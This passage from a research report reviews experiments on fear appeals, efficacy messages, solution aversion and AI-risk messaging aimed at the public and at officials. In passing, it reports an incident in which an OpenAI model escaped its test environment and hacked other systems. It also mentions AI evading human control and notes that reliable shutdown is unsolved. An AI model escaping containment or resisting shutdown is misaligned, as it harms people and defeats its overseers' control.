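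Fear messages can also backfire on beliefs even when they don't backfire on behaviour. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper on three ways of countering anti-vaccine attitudes, describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The large meta-analyses would probably miss such an effect because they pooled attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action. They didn't test whether frightened people came to doubt the danger. The EPPM predicts this kind of denial, and it is the outcome that matters most for belief in an AI warning.

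How frightening a message is seems to matter less than Janis or Witte supposed, at least above a moderate level. In the 21 samples Tannenbaum and colleagues found with at least three levels of fear, going from the middle level to the highest changed the outcome by −0.05 (confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), which is consistent with a modest loss or a modest gain. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that test the same person at different levels of fear, and these do find that persuasion rises and then falls as fear increases. Advocates should therefore not expect much from making a moderately alarming warning extremely alarming.

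A frightening message that offers no remedy probably doesn't backfire in general. It usually persuades people a little, and one that offers a credible remedy persuades them perhaps twice as much. Backfire can't be ruled out among people who are convinced that nothing can be done, because there are few experiments on them.

### Hope and fear about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is, because no individual can avert the harm alone. Some writers on climate have adopted the strong prediction from health research. *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act*, for example, states that fear motivates pro-environmental action only when a strong efficacy message comes with it. The health meta-analyses include a few experiments on environmental topics. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, these had the smallest effect of any topic, 0.06 across 11 comparisons,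 compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. The topics differ in many ways, but a frightening message may well achieve less when one reader's choice hardly changes the outcome.

Hopeful messages can make action seem less necessary. *Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Hornsey and Fielding, an optimistic message about progress on emissions did not make people more politically engaged, and it made them feel less threatened and so see less need to act. In another, by Shepherd and Kay, people who read that their government had handled disasters competently were less politically engaged than people who read that it had been incompetent. A warning that makes a problem look solvable may therefore also suggest that someone is already solving it. Efficacy messages did better at changing feelings. Feldman and Hart found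 that four of them, including one on how well proposed climate solutions work, made people more hopeful, though the effect varied with political ideology.

Thorson and Pralle ran a pilot experiment with 398 Americans. Each person read a short article that presented an existing policy on child health, education or the environment as either a success or a failure. People who read about a failure trusted the government less to handle that issue, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The two groups rated the issue as equally important and were equally willing to get involved with a group working on it. The result suggests that stories of past failure, which advocates often use to show urgency, may damage confidence in the next remedy without making people care more. However, the study was small, and both groups already cared a lot about these issues (an average rating of 4.0), which left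 little room for an increase.

The most informative climate experiment for this report is in *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023). The paper studied political efficacy, which it defines as the belief that government responds to citizens' demands. This is a belief about a collective remedy. At the outset, only 18% of participants agreed even somewhat that the US government responds when groups of citizens push for policy on issues like climate change.

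Page and colleagues recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that the government had recently made substantial progress on it. All watched a video about global warming and emissions targets. For two thirds, the video also explained the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, which Congress had passed in August 2022. Half of this group then watched an openly fictional five-minute cartoon about a young woman whose dog has died in a heatwave. She and an elderly man organise a climate march that becomes part of a movement that forces the government to act.

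The facts about the law raised political efficacy by only 0.07 standard deviations, had no effect on donations or other action, and reduced people's desire for further government action by 0.11. The cartoon raised political efficacy by a further 0.5 standard deviations and motivation by 0.6. Participants could promise part of a possible $80 prize to climate lobbying groups, and those who saw the cartoon promised $2.88 more than the control group's average of $14.94. They were also about 54% more likely to click through to a map of climate marches, which around 8% of the control group did.

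Participants could also email Congress through an outside website, a step that legislators would notice more directly. About 15% of the control group clicked the link, and the cartoon did not change this rate, even though it greatly strengthened the belief that citizens can change policy. Page and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 2.3 percentage points.

Page and colleagues checked whether participants were just trying to please them. One to four days later, most participants took a second survey that appeared to be from a different researcher and about politics in general. The cartoon still raised political efficacy, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and increased donations to climate lobbying. But donations to other causes rose too, so part of the effect may have been a greater willingness to give to political groups in general.

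It is harder to say why the cartoon worked. When Page and colleagues controlled statistically for political efficacy and feelings of motivation, the effect on donations and other actions shrank substantially, and it shrank most when they controlled for both. This suggests that the cartoon worked partly by strengthening people's belief that action works, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomised who saw the cartoon, not what viewers came to believe. The cartoon also made people sadder, angrier and slightly more worried about the climate, so a message designed to raise efficacy alone, without the death of the dog, might have done less. Page and colleagues cite nine earlier papers that tried brief interventions to raise efficacy about climate change, with limited success.

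*Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* found a similar advantage for fiction in a nationally representative sample of 903 UK adults. Stories about characters who deliberately acted to protect the environment raised both support for climate policies and intentions to act individually and collectively. Stories in which the characters did the same things for their health or social status were less effective. This makes it a little less likely that the American result depended on one cartoon, though the British researchers measured only support and intentions.

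Most of the experiments on environmental messages come from the United States. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review of messages that present environmental problems as health problems, covers 54 studies, 37 of them American and 3 British. People's belief that government responds to citizens presumably depends on their government, so these results may not transfer to other political systems.

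### From a flu shot to a vote

In most of the health experiments, readers control the remedy themselves, whereas a legislator needs a majority. That control probably explains some of the weak results for self-efficacy messages. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that efficacy information may not raise confidence that is already high, and people are often already confident that they can get vaccinated. Legislators have more room to gain confidence that they can pass an AI law, but they also have less reason to believe a message that promises success.

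Response efficacy transfers better in one respect, since legislators, like students, have reason to ask whether a remedy would work before supporting it. But the health researchers could usually say with confidence that their remedy worked, as with the tetanus vaccine, and no one can honestly say the same about testing AI models before release. An advocate who wants the larger effect in the table may be tempted to overstate how well a remedy would work.

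In the 17 comparisons with unfavourable messages, frightening messages that cast doubt on the remedy did about as well, on average, as those that left out its effectiveness. One example, admitting that condoms sometimes fail, is close to what an honest advocate would have to admit about AI testing. Admitting that a remedy is only partly effective may therefore not be much less persuasive than omitting the subject, though it is probably less persuasive than an unqualified claim.

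In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only the severity of a harm improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed readers' personal risk improved all three. Warnings of human extinction stress an extreme harm, but the danger can seem abstract even though the reader would die with everyone else. Fear appeals also worked about twice as well for one-time acts as for repeated ones, with effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21. Signing a statement or co-sponsoring a bill is a one-time act, but getting a law passed and keeping it enforced takes years of repeated effort. The lower figure may therefore be the better guide to whether warnings lead to laws that are passed and enforced.

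The participants differ from legislators too. University students made up 145 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, and the average age was about 23. They read the message once and heard no opposing arguments from lobbyists. The experiments therefore give a reasonable estimate of the direction in which an efficacy message shifts attitudes and intentions, but a poor estimate of how much it would influence a government.

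## Experiments on how a disliked remedy affects belief in the problem

Most of the remedies in the fear-appeal experiments, such as vaccines, were not politically controversial at the time. Laws are often controversial, and solution aversion predicts that people who dislike a law will doubt the problem it is meant to solve. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same evidence of a problem and changing only the proposed remedy.

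### The original four studies

Campbell and Kay ran one correlational study and three experiments, with 120 to 188 people in each experiment. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then read about either a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. According to Duke Today, 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. A column in the Bangor Daily News (2014) gave 17% and 64% for what seems to be the same comparison, but Duke's figures are probably more reliable because they come from the researchers' own university.

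The second experiment, on air pollution, included only Republicans. Those with unusually strong free-market views were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's account of the harm when the remedy suited those views. In the third experiment (the fourth study), people read about violent home break-ins and a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposal was for looser laws. This suggests that solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives.

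This pattern violates the cost-benefit rule, because disliking a carbon tax is a reason to vote against it, not to forecast less warming. The pattern can't be defended on the grounds that a forecast should take the remedy into account, because people who expect a remedy to work should forecast less warming, and Republicans forecast more after reading about the remedy they presumably trusted. A better defence is that Republicans who read about a carbon tax may suspect that the temperature figure comes from people who already wanted the tax. The experiment can't separate that suspicion from simple dislike.

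The 33-point gap is probably an overestimate. If the largest experiment was split evenly by party and remedy, each group of Republicans had 47 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 15 to 50 points. With groups that small, a gap must be about 20 points to reach statistical significance, so the effects that small studies detect tend to be overestimates. The yes-or-no measure may also exaggerate the gap. Participants had just read the 3.2-degree figure, and someone who lowered their own estimate to 3.1 would have counted as disagreeing. Campbell and Kay told Duke Today that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

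Comparing two remedies also doesn't show whether proposing regulation lowered belief in the problem or proposing a market remedy raised it. An advocate deciding whether to mention a remedy at all needs a comparison with a third group that reads only the warning.

### Later tests

Conservatives became more accepting of climate change when a message highlighted possible free-market solutions, according to a study that Graham Dixon of Ohio State University discussed in a 2017 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The result supports the idea that disliking a remedy can make people less likely to believe in the problem.

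*Not My Pandemic* (2021) tested the effect with COVID-19 and found weaker support for it. The study recruited 611 Americans in September 2020, about half from each party, and kept the 438 who finished and passed attention checks. Participants watched a one-minute video that stressed either government regulation or market competition as the way to handle the pandemic. Both videos ended with expert forecasts of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own forecasts.

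The video made no difference to the average forecast. Conservatives gave higher forecasts after the market video only when they assumed that people followed the guidelines, while strong supporters of free markets did so only when they assumed that people did not. Two of the four tests came out as predicted, with no obvious reason why it was those two. Liberals' forecasts did not change. They became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines after the market video, but that is a view about a remedy, not about the severity of the problem.

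The clearest failure to replicate is in Brookfield's (2016) master's thesis, *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*. Fifty students read that 63% of injured undocumented workers had received little or no care and that 40% of undocumented workers had reported wage theft. They then read either a lenient or a strict plan for legalising these workers and estimated both percentages themselves. Economically conservative students put the share of neglected injuries about 13 points higher after the strict plan than after the lenient one, but their estimates of wage theft did not depend on the plan.

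Brookfield repeated the experiment online with 243 adults, and the effect disappeared on both questions. A failed manipulation doesn't seem to explain this, because conservatives in the second sample did prefer the strict plan, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their estimates of the harm did not reflect that preference.

Other experiments suggest that people dislike remedies for reasons besides party ideology. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, varied whether 1,915 Americans read recommendations for voluntary changes in behaviour or for new laws to limit climate change. Regardless of the message's source, the recommendations to change behaviour reduced belief that climate change is speeding up, trust in climate scientists and support for candidates who favour climate action. Free-market ideology explains this poorly, because voluntary recommendations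 involve no government compulsion. A better explanation is reactance, the irritation people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom. Bilfinger and colleagues (2026), whose research is described in Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, found that appeals to change individual behaviour provoke more reactance than messages about political measures.

Mother Jones (2026) reported on a survey of more than 3,000 Germans, which found that mandates restricting lifestyles, such as bans on driving in city centres, could weaken pro-environmental values even among people who cared about the climate. The survey was about values and political backlash, so it is only indirect evidence on whether disliking a remedy reduces belief in the problem.

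The largest relevant study suggests a big effect is unlikely. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little between the parties, which counts against theories that messages aimed at one side work mainly on that side. In five earlier replication studies with 3,216 people, the team had found limited evidence that three of the most-cited strategies persuade people.

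Campbell and Kay are both co-authors of the megastudy, so one of the ten messages was probably based on solution aversion. The megastudy isn't a direct replication, though, because it measured how much a message improves attitudes, whereas an advocate of a carbon tax would want to know how much the tax reduces belief in the problem. But if a well-designed message improves attitudes by a few points, it would be surprising if one disliked remedy lowered belief by thirty. The evidence fits better with an effect of a few points among people who dislike the remedy, which varies by topic and is sometimes absent.

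### Does the doubt come first?

People who doubt a problem may dislike the remedy because of that doubt. Someone who thinks climate change is unlikely to do much harm, for example, has good reason to oppose an expensive carbon tax. This could explain some or all of the correlation between disliking a remedy and doubting the problem in non-experimental studies, including Campbell and Kay's own. It can't explain the results of their experiments, because random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in how much they doubted the problem beforehand.

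The same ambiguity returns in Brookfield's second experiment. After the main test failed, Brookfield looked at conservatives who had read the strict plan and found that those who supported it more also thought the harm more common. Each extra point of support went with an estimate of neglected injuries about five percentage points higher. But Brookfield had not assigned anyone to support the plan, so readers whom the article had convinced that the harm was common may have been keener on a plan to legalise the workers as a result.

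Partisanship is harder to separate from solution aversion, even in an experiment, because a carbon tax is both a remedy that Republicans dislike and a sign that Democrats are behind the message. Rode and Ditto (2021), reviewing the partisan divide on climate, add that conservatives may be reacting to the consequences of climate change as well as to its solutions, since both threaten the existing order. *Not My Pandemic* accepts that party leaders strongly influence opinion and presents solution aversion as an additional cause. Liberals in that study saw COVID-19 as a greater threat than conservatives did, and which video conservatives watched changed only some of their forecasts. Everyone in the air pollution experiment was a Republican, so it provides some evidence that free-market values matter apart from party.

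### Would it happen with AI?

No published experiment appears to have varied the remedy attached to an AI warning and then measured belief in the risk. The closest surveys are correlational. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 59.8% of people who thought current regulation was not strict enough were strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought it appropriate. Solution aversion could explain that gap, but people who are worried about AI could also want stricter rules because of that worry. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) takes the second view, treating perceived risk as one influence on support for regulation.

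*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers slight evidence against a strong effect of disliking a remedy on belief in the problem. In its conjoint experiment, people chose between invented policy packages whose features varied at random. Those who saw AI as risky more strongly preferred rules aimed at safety over rules aimed at innovation. People's views on how to regulate, and at which level, depended less on perceived risk. If dislike of government regulation were making many people doubt the danger, perceived risk should be closely tied to whether they wanted governments or companies to write the rules.

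AI also divides the public less than climate change does. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) made the same observation about advanced democracies as the starting point for a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Solution aversion depends on people already disliking the remedy, and the group that dislikes AI regulation still seems fairly small. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 72.9% of people who called current rules too strict still supported legal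 requirements for AI.

Legislators and technology executives may be more like the Republicans in the climate experiment. Many have settled opinions on regulation, and some lawmakers already oppose particular AI bills. Executives are also being asked to change their own behaviour, the kind of request that backfired in Palm and colleagues' experiment.

A warning that proposes a ban or a licensing regime may therefore make people who dislike regulation more doubtful about the danger, probably by a few percentage points. Public research into AI safety, or better protection of models against theft, gives them less to object to and may avoid the effect. But no remedy is neutral for everybody. Research costs public money, and people who distrust the armed forces or the AI companies might become more sceptical if a warning proposed giving either of them more power, which would be equivalent to the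 gun-law result.

Testing this would not be hard, because *Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who take public positions, has a suitable design. Participants read a newspaper article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The article contained only information, a proposal for a law to warn the public, or a proposal for a law that regulated and mandated solutions. The study examined the scientist's credibility, but a version about AI could ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points on a yes-or-no question, researchers would need about 2,450 people for each remedy, all of whom would have to dislike regulation.

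### Solvable problem or pretext

A remedy can also make a warning more believable. Feinberg and Willer (2011) found that dire climate messages reduced scepticism when they presented the problem as solvable and increased it when they did not. This happened only among people who strongly believed that the world is just, perhaps because a disaster with no way out contradicts that belief. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) returned to the experiment in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* because psychologists disagree about whether direness and solvability interact in this way. The mechanism is therefore possible but not established.

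These findings are compatible with Campbell and Kay's, because a remedy suggests that something can be done, which makes the danger easier to face, but also suggests what the person giving the warning might want. The prospect of a solution is likely to matter more to readers who approve of the remedy or don't mind it. Those who already oppose it have a motive to treat the danger as a pretext. Climate Matters notes that annoyed readers look for reasons why the message is wrong and may question the messenger's credibility.

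Proving that a remedy would work may not help persuade people who dislike it. Evidence that licensing would stop dangerous AI systems addresses the doubts of someone who thinks licensing is useless, but it makes licensing seem more likely to someone who fears it. The same sentence from an advocate could therefore make supporters on a divided committee more eager to act and opponents more doubtful of the risk. A survey would average the two reactions, but a few doubtful legislators can matter more than that average if they decide whether a bill gets a hearing.

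## Experiments on AI risk messages with the public

Only a few researchers have tested AI warnings on the public, and they have mostly varied the danger described or the tone rather than the remedy. Pollsters have compared remedies, but usually without including a warning. Together, this evidence gives a partial answer to whether a better remedy makes an AI warning more persuasive.

### Fear, hope and a federal regulator

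In one early experiment, a master's student at the University of Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article about how future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through bad actors or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing. The student modelled several of the experiment's questions on polls from 2023.

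The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low. On average, they did not respond with the denial that the EPPM predicts, but they found the article less credible than readers of the other articles found theirs, which limited its effect.

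The results on policy were more mixed. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. The student's analysis suggested that the hopeful article worked partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective. Feelings of hope don't seem to explain the effect, since people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation. Support for a six-month pause rose most after the fearful article, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support one.

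If these results hold, the best message depends on the remedy. Describing work that is already reducing the risk might weaken the case for a pause, but it would not weaken the case for a regulator. As with the climate cartoon, though, the belief that action works may not be what caused the effect. The study also used only one article for each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways. The student asked readers to treat the results with caution because this was a first study, done over one summer, and it tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

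Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. A hopeful warning about AI therefore probably needs to express hope about the measure it proposes, because hope about AI itself gives people a reason not to regulate it.

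The largest experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed more in content than in style.

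Headlines about existential threats from AI made people rate it as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

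These findings concern attention and belief, the lowest steps of uptake. They suggest that a warning about extinction need not crowd out other warnings, at least in the minutes after people read it. They provide little evidence about remedies, because the treatments varied the kind of danger but did not pair the same danger with different solutions. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their main article reports only how people rated each outcome's likelihood and impact and AI's capability to cause it.

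### Whether talk of extinction puts people off

Some campaigners have concluded that warnings of extinction don't move the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. And they engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, in the hope that public pressure on those subjects will also produce measures against the larger risks.

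The three reasons come from research on other subjects, so applying them to AI is an inference. The Oxford student's fearful article and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines both raised belief in the risk, which counts against the idea that most people dismiss extinction messages in self-defence. Defensiveness might still stop people from acting on what they believe, and neither set of results rules this out.

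In the paper's own experiment, 1,063 Americans ranked messages about AI risk in October 2025. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this result by placing existential risk last among all demographic groups, when it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

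A ranking of this kind shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. The exercise had no comparison group that saw no message, so all 18 messages might have increased willingness to act, or none might have. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. What people call compelling can also be a poor guide to what makes them act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised trial of advertisements for local climate events that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. People said they preferred the polite invitations, but the urgent ones worked better.

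Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and much of the paper's other evidence comes from Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also cites the survey among polls in which about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, and describes that concern as holding steady. That is roughly the same share as were concerned about jobs. But one advocate has quoted the same survey as showing that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different questions, so the survey is weak support for the claim that extinction warnings have failed.

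Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that researches social movements, published better evidence on action in March 2026. In its preregistered, randomised trial, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then had a chance to act. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

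Perceived tractability is one possible explanation for this large gap. Residents can stop a data centre by going to a planning meeting, as some American towns have done, but few people can imagine what they would do to prevent extinction. People also find extinction less likely and more remote, and the trial varied the harm without separating these explanations. To test the effect of tractability, researchers could show all participants the same extinction warning and give some of them a specific action to take.

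Frank warnings have changed beliefs in other settings. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people did not change their answer. Of the others, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it.

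Most of the audience was already worried, and there was no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. The question also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. It therefore measured how much danger people expected if nobody acts, and did not measure whether the talk made them more or less hopeful about preventing it.

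The general public also seems to have become more aware of the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI or something similar without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group considers the measure rough and puts little weight on the 34% figure. Chance alone would not easily produce the latest rise in samples of that size, but media coverage and more capable AI could explain it as well as any campaign could.

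Advocates may be able to combine concrete harms and catastrophe in one message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) tested messages in July and August 2026 on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The most successful case for safety guardrails began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to describe an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. The warning of catastrophe came with a remedy and followed examples that people could recognise, but focus groups can't show which of these mattered or whether the effect lasted beyond the session. Campaigners who warn members of parliament bluntly about extinction also report success, and that audience has more power to act.

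### Remedies in competition

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a remedy depends on the alternative. In June 2026, the institute polled 1,007 likely US voters and made them choose between pairs of policies. Most chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, over no regulation. Only about a fifth chose the ban over mandatory safety standards. Voters' answers about local data centres shifted in the same direction.

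| Remedy | Alternative offered | Chose the remedy | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on AI systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

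Most of the ban's supporters evidently cared more about having some kind of rule than about having a ban. This helps to interpret a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In that poll, 64% of US adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, almost the same share as chose the ban over no regulation. A lawmaker could reasonably expect much of this support to move to a milder measure once somebody proposed one.

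The wording of the options may also explain part of the result. The institute described its safety standards as including guardrails to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, but didn't mention how well they would work. Similarly, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a "guaranteed" off switch, although researchers regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Polls like this measure support for a remedy on the assumption that it works. A useful follow-up would be to tell half the respondents that experts doubt whether the standards would stop a system that escapes control.

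Voters also care who runs the remedy. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of 1,690 US adults thought industry-drafted rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. In *UK Compass*'s survey of 2,774 British adults, only 10% trusted voluntary industry guidelines. A voluntary code is usually the easiest remedy for a government to adopt, so the most politically feasible remedy may be one the public distrusts.

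None of these polls attached different remedies to the same warning. The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* came closer to doing this. It surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. Whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international, mattered about a quarter as much. But respondents read a balanced account of benefits and risks rather than a warning, and none of the policies was a ban or a liability rule.

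Surveys also link support for regulation to what people think of the rules and of those who enforce them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* reports a German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023, in which support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Bullock and colleagues found that support for slowing AI development and for banning some systems was higher among Americans who trusted the government more and lower among those who trusted AI companies. People may support rules because they expect the government to enforce them well, which would be a form of response efficacy.

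These are correlations, and people who already want strict laws tend to call existing ones inadequate. The German analysis drew a network of arrows between people's answers, but it assumed beforehand that some groups of answers could not influence others. The arrows therefore partly reflect that assumption and can't show that changing people's view of the rules would change their support.

### From polls to legislatures

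The public in these countries strongly favours regulating AI, and neither fear nor hope seems to reduce that support. Lawmakers have still been slow to act. US policies are among the furthest from what citizens in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* preferred, including American citizens. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences with policy on nearly 1,800 US questions over two decades. After controlling for the influence of economic elites and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence.

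One reason is that respondents can approve of a policy without giving anything up. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the Seismic survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, and argue that organised interests largely decide policy on subjects the public ranks low. A legislator who reads that 78% of voters prefer safety standards to no regulation learns that supporting standards is probably safe, but not whether anyone would vote differently because of it. Companies that oppose a bill, however, can be expected to notice a legislator's support for it.

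Polls can still make legislators more likely to act on a warning by raising their estimate of the chance that a measure will pass (*q* in the cost-benefit rule). This effect is likely strongest for remedies that voters of both parties accept. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats chose mandatory standards over no regulation.

Lawmakers also differ from typical poll respondents. In the seven-country experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs gave less priority to safety over innovation than other respondents did, and more to government control over company control. Most legislators belong to that group, so they may be a little harder to alarm than the average voter but more inclined to favor a government remedy.

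## Experiments with politicians and officials

Polls of the public are only weak evidence of how lawmakers react to a remedy, so several research teams have run experiments on officials. They worked mostly by email and with local or state officials, who are numerous enough to divide into groups at random. Most of the experiments dealt with ordinary government business, such as evictions, unpaid taxes and climate plans, but one concerned AI.

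### Choosing between programmes

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) is the most detailed test of what officials look for in a remedy. In November 2025, 1,713 employees of American cities and counties imagined working for an invented city, Cityville. In one version they worked for its housing authority. Cityville's eviction rate was 6%, against an average of 4% in cities of its size, and their manager wanted promising ways to reduce it. Each participant saw four tables that compared two programmes, such as free lawyers in eviction court and mediation between landlords and tenants. For each table, they recommended one programme or neither. Other participants did the same for youth crime or staff burnout.

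The tables described each programme on 15 dimensions, including its effect, its cost, how researchers had evaluated it and what the city council thought of it. As in the conjoint experiment on AI policies, the researchers chose the entries at random. In real life an effective programme may also have better studies, a bigger budget and more political support, so an official who picks it might be responding to any of these. In the experiment, programmes with a large effect were on average no cheaper, more popular or better studied than programmes with no effect, so if officials recommended them more often, the effect must have been the reason.

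Suppose officials recommended 25% of the programmes described as having no effect and 53% of those described as having a large one. The 28-point difference is the average marginal component effect, the change in the chance of a recommendation when one entry in the description changes, averaged over the other entries. Researchers can compare the same choices by cost or politics, so one experiment measures the effect of every dimension.

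| Description of the programme | Rise in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect, compared with none | 28 points |
| Favourable politics, compared with unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost, compared with high | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing staff, budgets or programmes | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result, compared with an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| Tested on 5,000 people, compared with 20 | 3.2 points |
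| Tested in a randomised experiment, compared with focus groups | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

Response efficacy mattered about three times as much as politics and five times as much as cost. The effects of politics, cost and fit with existing processes add up to 20 points. Adding them is reasonable because Spohn and colleagues found that the weight officials gave to high effectiveness did not depend on cost or any other dimension. By this sum, an effective programme that was expensive, unpopular and awkward to run was still about 8 points more likely to be recommended than an ineffective one that was cheap, popular and easy to run. Under Kingdon's stricter criteria, an idea that fails on cost or feasibility drops out however well it would work.

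The figures depend on how far apart the researchers set the extremes, so they don't necessarily mean that officials would prefer Bourgon's ambitious international coalition to the interim testing rule. A large effect meant, for example, cutting evictions by half a standard deviation, or from 6% to 4.5%. One of the high-cost programmes returned three dollars for every four spent. Bad politics meant an opposed council, a reluctant department, complaints from the people the programme served, or hostile news coverage. No programme in the tables was nearly as hard to adopt as an agreement between rival countries to stop building smarter-than-human AI. If one had been, feasibility would presumably have counted for more.

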